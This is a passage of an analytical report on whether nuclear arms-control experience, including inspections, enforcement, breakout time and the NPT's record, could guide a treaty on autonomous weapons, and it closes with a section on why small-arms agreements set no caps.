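The same drone may have a manual and an autonomous mode, so an inspector would have to read its control software. In *Verification Is Possible*, the physicist Jürgen Altmann (2024) expects armed forces to reject this as much too intrusive. Even if they allowed it, they could upload a different version soon after the inspector left.

A sampling calculation shows how serious this is. Suppose that a share *f* of a large stock of drones breaks the rules, and an inspector picks *n* of them at random. Each drone has a chance of 1 − f of complying, so the chance that all of them comply is (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore

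P = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 5% of the drones are in breach and an inspector checks 45 at random, the chance of finding at least one in breach is 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90%. The chance is about the same whether the stock contains 10,000 drones or 100,000. A 95% chance would take 59 checks. If only 1% were in breach, a 90% chance would take about 230 checks. According to Baker, the IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detection for the most sensitive nuclear material, so an inspectorate for drones could apparently match that with fairly modest effort.

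But the formula assumes that an inspector can recognise a drone in breach on the day of the inspection. Suppose an army plans to use 500 of its 10,000 drones autonomously, but has loaded the necessary software on only 50 when the inspector arrives. Only 0.5% of the drones are then in breach, and an inspector who checks 45 will find one only about 20% of the time. If the army has not yet loaded the software on any drones, the inspector will find nothing even after checking all 10,000, and the army could load it on all of them that night.

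Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem, since a state could divert material the day after a visit. But the state would need at least about a week to make the metal parts for a bomb, and it would leave evidence such as a broken seal or a missing container. If a software update takes ten minutes, an inspector would have to return every ten minutes to catch it in time. The army could also delete the software before the next visit, and no inventory would show anything missing.

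If a treaty banned any drone "capable" of autonomous attack, the word used in the GGE's definition, inspectors could look for cameras and computers, which are harder to change quickly than software. But many permitted drones would carry the same equipment.

### Detection and secrecy

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have made the most systematic attempt to explain which technologies states can control. They looked at 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms. For each, they asked whether an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and whether it is used narrowly or widely across the armed forces and the economy.

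If the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, states need more inspection to detect cheating. If the technology is in wide use, each inspection is likely to expose other military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe think control is hardest when both conditions hold, because any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating reveals too much. They call this combination the "dead zone".

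| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Versions easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: the superpowers agreed on limits | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| **Versions hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites: almost no agreements |

Nuclear technology is highly dual-use, but nuclear plants are separate from most other things a country wants to protect, so an inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about where the army keeps its tanks. West Germany worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors might steal industrial secrets, but those secrets concerned nuclear technology. Drone inspections would reveal more about a country's military, because inspectors who visited every factory and unit that handled drones would see a large part of a modern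 army.

The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons in the 1970s and 1980s illustrate the dead zone. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. The Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the United States had no good way to prove it wasn't one. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections close enough to help would carry an unacceptable risk of disclosure.

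The evidence for the dead zone is suggestive but thin. Only five technologies fall into it, and one is the motor vehicle, which few governments would have wanted to limit. The only agreement on any of the five is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had major verification problems. The extreme usefulness of drones may explain the lack of limits on them just as well as secrecy does. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other factors matter and claim only that technology has a separate effect.

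However, their framework probably understates how hard it would be to check compliance for autonomous weapons. It covers how to tell military products from civilian ones, but a treaty on autonomy would also require telling permitted weapons from banned ones, and the two may be the same machine.

The history of arms control offers some hope, because technologies can become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a missile freeze, partly because space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets stood on well-known launch pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Autonomous drones might also become recognisable if armies built them without any radio link.

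### Can technology reduce what inspectors need to see?

States rarely let an adversary examine a weapon closely. CNAS (2022), a think tank in Washington, points out that information which would reassure a rival can also reveal weaknesses. An enemy that had a drone's target-recognition software could work out how to repaint its own vehicles so that the drone missed them, and might also learn how to make the drone attack something else.

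Nuclear inspectors have found ways around this. Under New START, Russia and the United States opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

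Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that AI has no equivalent of that measurement. Researchers can partly reconstruct how a neural network reaches its results, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. This is a serious obstacle to proving that a weapon will behave safely. It matters less for checking whether a weapon needs human approval, because that may depend on a few lines of ordinary code. It is harder to prove that the weapon is still running the code an inspector approved when it is later used.

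*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses devices built into computing hardware that would let states prove facts about how they use AI. A state might, for example, prove that its drones require a human in the loop. If nobody could bypass such a device, it could solve the update problem for the drone that contains it. The state could not use it to prove that it had no other drones, or that nobody had attached a second computer to the airframe, which is an easy way to cheat on a cheap quadcopter.

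Cryptography could help protect secrets. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that states could use to track individual warheads without revealing sensitive details. A related method lets the owner of an AI model prove that the model produced a certain output, but it is still slow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a test in which one proof took 803 seconds for a medium-sized language model on a powerful data-centre chip. A drone's vision model could be far smaller, and its owner could compute the proof after the mission. But the proof would cover only the outputs the owner chose to submit.

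Inspectors would also have to trust their own equipment, which the host country may have supplied or handled. Under New START, they tested neutron detectors mainly by holding them near a known radiation source, with little or no checking of the software inside. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) calls authenticating such equipment an open problem. Inspectors who can't be sure about the software in a simple neutron detector would have much more trouble with the software in an armed drone.

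### Baker's lessons for AI treaties

Baker's study is more optimistic, but it is about a different kind of AI. Baker reviewed three groups of nuclear agreements: those on non-proliferation, those between Washington and Moscow, and those on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used system of checks has had no known major failure, though weaker earlier systems have. This record is encouraging, but states rarely tried to cheat the strongest systems, so they have not been severely tested.

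The study then considers a treaty on training large AI models, which takes thousands of specialised chips. States would declare their data centres, inspectors would count the chips, and a tamper-evident log on each chip would record what that chip had done. Baker concludes that, with preparation, the main obstacles would be no worse than those states overcame in the nuclear field. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check the chips without exposing private data, and governments would have to set up a limited system early, with enough legal flexibility to expand it later.

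This could support some rules on military AI. One of Baker's examples is a requirement that developers train large models for autonomous weapons in ways that reduce unintended behaviour. But the approach works only if developers cannot avoid it by using ordinary chips. Ordinary chips are enough for small drones, so export controls on advanced chips would also have little effect on them.

The advice to start small is easier to apply. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors, and states would have seen unannounced inspections as an unacceptable violation of their sovereignty. In the 1960s the agency extended them to other declared facilities, and after the discovery in Iraq it began looking for undeclared ones. Changes that needed ratification took years longer than those the agency could make by majority vote. A treaty on autonomous weapons might begin with large armed drones,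 which are few and expensive, and give its inspection agency some freedom to add new methods.

### Recording who authorised an attack

Altmann thinks inspectors should stop trying to prove what a weapon could do and check what it did. With the physicist Mark Gubrud, Altmann proposed in 2013 that states should keep secure records showing that a person controlled each attack. Altmann's 2024 article sets out the scheme in some detail:

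- The control station records the images the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and the commander. The weapon separately records when it fired.
- Software computes a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the original. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
- The control station sends its code to the weapon right after the attack, and the weapon stores it. This shows that a radio link existed.
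- An international organisation collects the codes, while the army keeps the records.
- Months later, when the information no longer helps the enemy, the organisation asks for some of the records and checks that they still match their codes.

Sampling is useful again for recorded attacks, because a software update can't change an attack that has already happened. If 5% of the recorded attacks lacked proper human authorisation, 45 random checks would again find at least one about 90% of the time. But the list of attacks has to be complete. An army that wanted to hide an autonomous attack would not record it, so the organisation would have to compare the list with wreckage, videos and witness accounts.

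The codes would prove that nobody had altered a record after sending in its code, but not that the record was genuine. An army could stage a video of an operator at a console, although doing this convincingly for thousands of attacks, with matching times and images, would be difficult. The records would show that someone pressed a button, but not whether that person had thought about the target. Inspectors could at least see how long the operator had looked at the image, which would be useful evidence when commanders approve whatever the software suggests.

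One-way attack drones need a different arrangement because they destroy their own records. Altmann proposes that they send the recorded information to the control station just before impact. But jamming may already have cut the link to a drone with terminal guidance by then. For such drones, the scheme could accept a record that ends when the operator locks on to the target. That record would show that a person chose the target, but not that the drone hit it.

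Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already routinely record remote attacks. This is plausible for a Reaper but less obvious for the millions of cheap drones that Ukraine buys, each of which would need a trustworthy record. Altmann also says researchers still need to study how states might cheat, and considers a lack of political will the main obstacle.

A more basic limitation for a non-proliferation treaty is that the records don't show who owns autonomous weapons, though they could support a rule that a human must control every attack. A state could build a large stock, and the records would show no violation until it used the weapons in a war.

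### Examining the evidence after an attack

Investigators could also look for signs of autonomy without the attacker's cooperation. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) suggests checking whether a drone reacts faster than any person could, or whether hundreds of drones adjust to events together in ways human operators couldn't coordinate. Kallenborn also suggests collecting and dismantling some of the many drones that armies lose.

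If a drone cannot receive commands, that is strong evidence that it operated by itself, but not conclusive, because it could also have flown to fixed coordinates without choosing a target. The Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia strike is more convincing because it also rests on recovered code. An army that expected such an investigation could undermine this evidence by encrypting the code, making the computer erase itself, or adding a cheap radio that it never used.

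Kallenborn regards the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a drone is not autonomous. The evidence seems weaker than that, because ordinary phone processors can also run AI software. Speed and numbers can also be misleading signs of autonomy. Kallenborn acknowledges that hundreds of drones arriving together may be following preprogrammed routes.

This kind of evidence can expose individual violations, especially careless ones, but it can't show that a state is complying. The warring sides will also have most of the wreckage, and each has reasons to accuse the other. In Libya, UN investigators could not publicly settle the question even though they had a mandate to investigate. An international laboratory that received drones from both sides and published its methods would be more credible. Kallenborn recommends investing in the forensic research such a laboratory would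 need.

### Visible limits, test procedures and informants

Inspectors are much better at checking things they can see. For ease of inspection, Altmann would prefer a ban on all armed drones, because bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible from outside. But around 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon. A treaty could still limit the number, size or payload of certain drones and have states exchange photographs and measurements, as European states have done for tanks. Inspectors could then count the drones at a base and measure a few.

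Counting weapons during inspections would prove that a state had no more than the permitted number at the inspected sites, but not that a human controlled them. Limits on visible equipment might suit a treaty on large swarms, because launchers and storage sites for thousands of drones are harder to hide than software. They would work less well for small quadcopters that fit in an ordinary van.

States could also exchange the procedures they use to test autonomous weapons, for example how they measure errors in fog or under jamming. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, warns that militaries could do great harm if they give poorly tested AI control of lethal weapons. Test procedures would show what a state considers good practice, and a joint demonstration could show that one weapon had passed. Neither would prove that the state tested its other weapons the same way or withdrew those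 that failed. Fujimoto and Benz see a role for such openness, which diplomats call confidence-building, when states are not ready for binding limits.

People who work on the weapons may know more than any inspector could find out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, partly because people can report whether loosely defined promises are being kept when a technical test can't measure this. A programmer could reveal that the approval button did nothing, or that commanders had ordered crews to switch to autonomous mode. This would work best in countries where it is safe to speak, which may not be the countries that others most want to check.

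### How much checking is enough?

Some treaties have worked with little inspection. The first American-Soviet limits on nuclear missiles relied officially on satellites and other remote sensing, and no state has ever demanded a surprise inspection, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Uppsala University (2026) argues that a group of willing states should agree on a ban on autonomous weapons without waiting for the major powers, as states did for cluster munitions. It expects the standard to spread and to damage the reputations of states that break it. But it finds that the most durable inspection systems arose when adversaries could lose everything if cheating went undetected.

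How much checking a treaty needs depends on what a cheater would gain. A treaty on autonomous drones could tolerate small violations, because ten hidden drones would hardly matter, whereas one hidden nuclear bomb could change the outcome of a war. The danger is a large, sudden violation. A state with 100,000 remotely piloted drones could comply for years and then make most of them autonomous with one software update, and its neighbours would know this when they decided whether to join. A ban on use might still restrain such a state, because others would see the attacks and could respond. Under a non-proliferation treaty, however, the neighbours would have given up their own autonomous weapons in return for a promise they could not check until the state broke it.

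## Breaches, withdrawal and the record of the nuclear treaty

IAEA inspectors can report a breach, but only governments can punish one, and their record is mixed. North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran while it was still a party to the treaty. Yet far fewer states have nuclear weapons than American officials expected in the 1960s, and the treaty may be part of the reason.

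### What follows a suspected breach

When inspectors find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's director general informs the agency's 35-state Board of Governors. The board tells the state to correct the breach, may cut off the agency's technical help, and reports the case to the UN Security Council. The board can decide by vote, so no single state can block its decisions.

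The UN Security Council can order every UN member to stop selling certain goods to the offender, and can authorise force. But any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, and they are the five countries that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons. If a treaty on autonomous weapons used this procedure, the United States, Russia and China could each block sanctions against themselves or a friendly government.

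Governments sometimes act without the Council, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Critics call the NPT a "scrap of paper" because it has no enforcement mechanism of its own. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* accepts that it has none, but argues that inspections still help because governments learn from them when and where to use sanctions or force.

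A state can also leave the treaty under Article X if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and describe the events, but it alone judges whether they are serious enough. Many governments argue that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving, but the treaty does not say who should hold it to account.

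### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and let inspectors in seven years later. They soon found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples, and asked to visit two sites where they suspected it had hidden waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal. The Security Council asked it to reconsider. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

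That deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. Other governments never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. The IAEA board reported the case to the Council again, but the Council imposed no broad sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

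CSIS gives the treaty some credit because North Korea evidently preferred to finish its bomb without inspectors present. That seems fair, and it means the inspections worked. Other governments had more than three and a half years of warning between the withdrawal and the test, but they had no response they were willing to use, because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul and China did not want its neighbour to collapse.

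### Iran up to November 2026

Iran's secret enrichment work became public in 2002. The IAEA board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions 15 months later. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted closer inspection, and other governments lifted sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran then exceeded the limits step by step, and from 2021 it enriched some uranium to 60%.

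On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States soon joined in. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany started the process that brought back the UN sanctions a month later. A second round of American and Israeli strikes began on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By November the conflict had become a frozen war, with rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz, according to *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026).

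The attacks of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They also ended most inspections. In the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. They have not been able to verify Iran's highly enriched uranium since the bombing. The IAEA does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). Its inspectors were due to see the plant for the first time on the day the strikes began.

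The two sides disagree about who is to blame. Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that this accusation reverses cause and effect and blames the victim of an attack, according to the Iranian state outlet PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran says it will resume meeting its obligations once conditions allow, and it has not left the NPT.

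Grossi is right about the law, but Najafi's complaint will worry governments that are considering a new treaty. A state that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons and a state outside the NPT bombed Iranian plants that were under inspection. The case shows that membership offers little protection once powerful states lose patience, though it does not show that honest members are at risk, because Iran had already broken its safeguards obligations.

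Military force could at least set back Iran's nuclear programme, because enrichment depends on large plants. A state that broke a treaty on autonomous weapons might have developed the decisive software in an ordinary office, and copies of it would survive an air strike.

### Nine nuclear states, and why there are not more

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). There were at most seven by 1975, counting India and Israel, and there are nine today. The defence department's list of likely new nuclear powers included China, India, Sweden, Australia and Japan. Of those five, only China and India built the bomb.

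The gap between forecast and outcome is weak evidence for the treaty, because the forecasts may have been bad. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed predictions made since the start of the Cold War and found that most were too pessimistic. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, blames the word "proliferation", a metaphor he says American experts have used carelessly since at least the 1960s. He argues that it has led them to overemphasise some parts of the historical record and overlook others.

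Of 13 statistical studies comparing members of the treaty with non-members, six found less proliferation among members, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. All of them face the problem that states choose whether to join, and a state that doesn't want nuclear weapons has less reason to stay out.

Comparing members with non-members can make the treaty look extremely effective even if it has done nothing. Suppose that 10 of 100 states want nuclear weapons and that the treaty changes no state's behaviour. If 88 of the 90 uninterested states join, along with two of the ten that want weapons, then two of the 90 members, or about 2%, are pursuing them. Outside the treaty, eight of ten states, or 80%, are pursuing them.

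The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used a range of variables to estimate how likely each country was to ratify the NPT, then paired country-years (one country in one year) that looked very similar except that one country had joined and the other had not. The estimated chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*.

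Matching can account only for what researchers can measure, and they can't measure the most important factor here, a government's private intentions. A government that wants a bomb has reason to hide it, and joining the treaty is a good way to do so. The data don't distinguish members that never wanted nuclear weapons from those that gave up the idea under pressure, or those that joined under one leader and regretted it under the next. CSIS therefore suggests that the treaty's effect may be a "fundamentally unidentified question", one that no statistical method can answer with the history available. The political scientist Richard Betts goes further and treats the NPT as an effect of restraint rather than a cause.

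Fuhrmann and Lupu found that only a quite strong hidden factor could reverse the direction of their result. A secret wish for a bomb could be that strong, so their exact percentages deserve little weight. But the treaty probably had some effect. No state has built a nuclear weapon while its plants were under NPT safeguards, and inspections revealed much of what is known about Iran's programme. The most worrying counter-example is Iraq, an NPT member. In 1991 investigators found that it had a complete weapon design and about 36 kg of weapons-grade uranium, and experts later concluded that it might have been less than a year from a test.

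Even if the effect is real, it comes from the whole regime, including inspections, supplier groups and the American alliances. A treaty on autonomous weapons that copied the text of the NPT without these would probably achieve much less. Defenders of the NPT also think it works partly through domestic politics, since operators of nuclear power plants want their government to comply so they can stay in business. Drone manufacturers would often have the opposite interest, because a breach would bring them orders.

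### The 2026 review conference and the end of New START

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The eleventh conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important reason was a statement in the final draft that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on the statement, but Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer included a passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear plants. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, never put the draft to the delegates because he could see they did not agree.

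Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Russia's foreign ministry did not consider it a tragedy, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti. Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time, and thinks review conferences should not focus on such issues. The treaty's obligations remain in force whether or not a conference agrees on a document, so "disastrous" may be too strong. But members have now gone 16 years without agreeing on how to strengthen the treaty. Autonomous weapons change much faster than nuclear ones, so a treaty on them would soon be out of date if its members could update its definitions only by consensus.

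The permitted nuclear powers have also stopped limiting their own arsenals by treaty. New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on strategic weapons for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the old limits but that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should already have begun, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*.

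On 19 November the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A non-proliferation treaty on autonomous weapons would almost certainly let these three countries keep them, so governments asked to give up the weapons would have even more reason to demand firm limits on the holders from the first day.

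### Breakout time

Breakout time is the interval between a decision to break the rules and a usable weapon. (Diplomats often mean something narrower, the time a state needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep that at about a year.) The whole sequence of inspection, board, Council and sanctions depends on this interval. Other governments can stop the weapon only if

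time to notice + time to respond < breakout time.

The response time has to include the months it takes for sanctions to hurt. The numbers in this table are invented, and the response time is eight months in every case.

| Invented case | Breakout time | Time to notice | Notice + respond | Can others stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb from low-enriched uranium, inspectors present | 12 months | 1 month | 9 months | Yes, with 3 months to spare |
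| Bomb from 60% uranium, inspectors shut out | 2 months | 3 months | 11 months | No |
| New drone swarm, developed from nothing | 24 months | 12 months | 20 months | Yes, with 4 months to spare |
| Software change to an existing drone fleet | 1 day | 1 month | 9 months | No |

Eight months is optimistic, given that the Council took 15 months to impose its first sanctions on Iran. In the last row, better inspection would not help, because even if other governments noticed the change within an hour, their response would still come almost eight months too late. The NPT's three-month notice period would also be of little use, since a state could finish and test its software during that time and load it on the day it left the treaty.

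A one-day breakout would be possible only if the software already existed and commanders trusted it. An army would want to test the software first, which might take a year or more and give other governments something to look for. But much of that testing would look like permitted work on terminal guidance.

A better reply from supporters of a treaty is that a late response may be good enough. Attacking North Korea became far more dangerous once it had the bomb. A fleet of autonomous drones wouldn't protect a state in the same way, so others could still punish it afterwards for breaking the treaty, and that prospect might deter it. Rivals could also respond quickly by changing the software on their own drones, which would limit what the state gained by cheating but could also end the treaty within days of a single breach. Deterrence is weakest when a government fears losing a war, because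 it then has the most reason to cheat and won't worry much about sanctions next year. Russia was already under heavy sanctions when its drones struck Zaporizhzhia.

### Proving who attacked and who chose the target

Punishing a state for using an autonomous weapon would require proof that it launched the drone and that no human selected the target. The state could deny either claim. If investigators were 80% sure that the state launched the drone and 60% sure that no human selected the target, and the two judgments were independent, they would be only 48% sure of the whole charge.

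Nuclear breaches are easier to trace to a state. Earthquake sensors around the world pick up a nuclear test, and an enrichment plant stands on the territory of the state that owns it. A drone may be launched from a ship or a neighbouring country, and by an armed group that a government supplies. In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles damaged two Saudi oil plants. The Houthi movement in Yemen claimed the attack, while the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied it. A UN panel concluded months later that the Houthis had not launched it, and the Security Council imposed no penalty. The dispute was only about who attacked, and nobody had to prove how the weapons had chosen their targets, which UN investigators could not establish in a separate case in Libya.

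Vetoes make the problem worse. A permanent member of the Security Council that wants to protect an ally can say that the evidence is inconclusive, which will often be true, instead of defending an autonomous attack.

### Maas's three lessons, and the case against the analogy

If enforcement carries over badly, other parts of the nuclear experience may still be useful. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, draws three lessons from it:

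- Norms that states build into institutions can slow or reverse the spread of a weapon.
- Organised communities of experts can get arms control started.
- Many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", so promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate.

His point about norms has the same problem as the statistics, since states may support a norm because they never wanted the weapon. It is still the most encouraging of the three for autonomous weapons, because a norm can work even when breakout time is short, if governments decide that using the weapon would be shameful.

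Experts helped design the nuclear safeguards, and a similar group could work out test standards or methods for examining wreckage. But Eoin McNamara (2024) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that AI experts' advice might be distorted because they are closer to commercial interests than nuclear scientists were, who mostly worked for governments.

The sociologist Charles Perrow introduced the term "normal accident" for failures that are bound to happen in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Small faults combine in ways no operator foresaw, too fast for anyone to step in. In 1979 American warning computers displayed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training exercise. Officers had several minutes to check with radar stations and found no sign of an attack. Two opposing swarms might react to each other within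 seconds, and a person watching a screen could do little. If Maas is right, requiring human control will not prevent such accidents. That is a reason to keep the number of armies with large swarms small, which supports Trager's aim, though not necessarily his method.

McNamara reports that opponents of the analogy think it does more harm than good, because lessons from a different field distract governments from designing the new rules AI needs. Governments develop and closely guard nuclear weapons, while private companies lead the development of AI. The first version of an AI system may be expensive, but others can then copy or adapt much of it fairly easily. Some critics add that a failure of AI would not threaten human existence as nuclear war does.

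That last objection matters less here than in debates about AI in general, since hardly anyone proposes controlling drones for fear that they might end humanity. The objection about copying is much stronger, because targeting software can be copied, which can shorten breakout time from months to a day.

McNamara takes a position between the two camps and thinks the debate has drawn too selectively on nuclear precedents. He recommends looking at reciprocal risk reduction, in which one rival takes a small step to lower tension and waits for the other to match it. For example, two armies could each announce that they will not send autonomous drones over towns. Neither would have to admit inspectors or accept a lower status than the other, and each would find out fairly soon if the other had broken its word.

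## Why no treaty covers automated small arms

An army can automate a rifle as well as a drone. Governments have discussed small arms at the UN since the 1990s, and four global agreements now deal with them. None of them limits how many guns a state may make or own, and none has inspectors. Their drafters were not thinking of guns that aim or fire without a person.

### The four agreements

UN members adopted the Programme of Action by consensus in July 2001 to curb the illicit trade in small arms. They agreed to control production, license exports, guard their stockpiles and make illegal manufacture and trafficking a crime. SEESAC (2026), a UN-backed small-arms office for south-eastern Europe, describes the programme as "politically binding", so a government that ignores it breaks no law. It formally covers every UN member. Its preamble reaffirms every state's right to make, import and keep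 small arms for its own defence, so it can't be read as capping them.

The International Tracing Instrument of 2005 has the same status. Under it, every gun should carry a unique mark showing its maker, country of manufacture and serial number, and governments should keep records so that police who seize a gun abroad can find out where it left legal possession. The main mark normally goes on the frame or receiver, which houses the gun's working parts (Nicolin, Domit et al., 2026, *Technological Developments in Small Arms*). The instrument only recommends marks on other parts, such as the barrel, and not all states require them.

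The Firearms Protocol, also from 2001, is a binding treaty with roughly 120 parties. It supplements a UN convention against organised crime, so most of its rules are for police and customs. Parties must criminalise trafficking, mark guns at manufacture and import, keep records for at least ten years, and license exports. It does not apply to sales between governments. The United States and Russia have not joined.

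The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is also binding, and it is the only one of the four that sets out when governments must refuse a sale. It covers eight categories of conventional weapon, from battle tanks to small arms and light weapons. (Light weapons, such as heavy machine guns, usually need a crew of two or three.) A party must refuse an export if it knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide or certain war crimes, and must weigh the risk of other serious abuses before it approves a sale. The treaty had 118 parties in August 2026, and another 25 states had signed but not ratified it, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026). China is a party, but Russia and India never signed. Of the 50 largest arms exporters, 33 are parties, 11 are signatories and five are neither, according to a presentation by the ATT Secretariat (2026).

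Parties must report on their arms trade, but many report late or in private. According to Control Arms (2026), a coalition that campaigns for the treaty, 63% of states have submitted every report they owe. Governments withhold 31% of the reports from the public.

West African states have gone further with a 2006 convention that bans transfers of small arms into the region unless a government obtains an exemption, for example for its own defence. Even this convention restricts trade but lets armies keep the weapons they already have.

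### Why nobody capped guns

The Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva, estimated that the world had just over one billion firearms at the end of 2017. Civilians held 857 million of them, armed forces 133 million and police about 23 million. Governments had registered only about 100 million of the civilian guns, or 12%. A treaty that limited possession would need a starting figure for each country, and most countries could not supply a reliable one. The Survey has also counted more than 1,000 companies in about 100 countries that make guns, ammunition or parts. By comparison, only 14 states have a significant uranium enrichment plant.

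Police officers, hunters, farmers and sport shooters use guns lawfully in most countries. The NPT could promise every member the peaceful uses of nuclear energy because a power reactor is not a bomb. Negotiators could not separate lawful from unlawful uses by type of gun, since a police force and a militia may carry the same rifle.

States also regard small arms as the minimum they need for self-defence, a right that the UN Charter protects. A country can guard its borders without nuclear weapons, but not without rifles. Whatever it received in return, no government could agree to go without small arms while others kept them, as the NPT's non-nuclear states do with nuclear weapons.

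US objections narrowed the agreements further. At the start of the 2001 conference, John Bolton, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, said the United States would not support limits on the legal trade and manufacture of small arms, a ban on civilian possession, or a rule that only governments could buy them. Many delegations, especially African ones, wanted text on civilian ownership and sales to armed groups, but they gave up both to keep the United States in the consensus. The conference president, Camilo Reyes of Colombia, publicly regretted that the concerns of one state had prevented agreement on these points.

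The Arms Trade Treaty had a similar history. In 2006 the United States cast the only vote against starting work on it. The Obama administration signed the treaty in September 2013, but ratification needs 67 votes in the Senate, and 53 senators had voted that March to keep the country out. In July 2019 the Trump administration notified the UN that the United States did not intend to become a party. In January 2026 President Trump also ordered American withdrawal from the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments voluntarily report their arms trade (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026).

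American gun owners' groups still follow these talks closely. *'We Have Lawyers'*, Shooting News Weekly's account of the June 2026 small-arms meeting from the National Rifle Association's side, warns that a proposed code of conduct for industry could make shippers, insurers and banks liable for crimes committed with guns. That reading is hostile, but it shows how quickly a technical measure becomes a domestic dispute in the United States. American politics is only part of the explanation, since Russia and India have stayed out of the Arms Trade Treaty without a comparable gun lobby.

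### The machine gun

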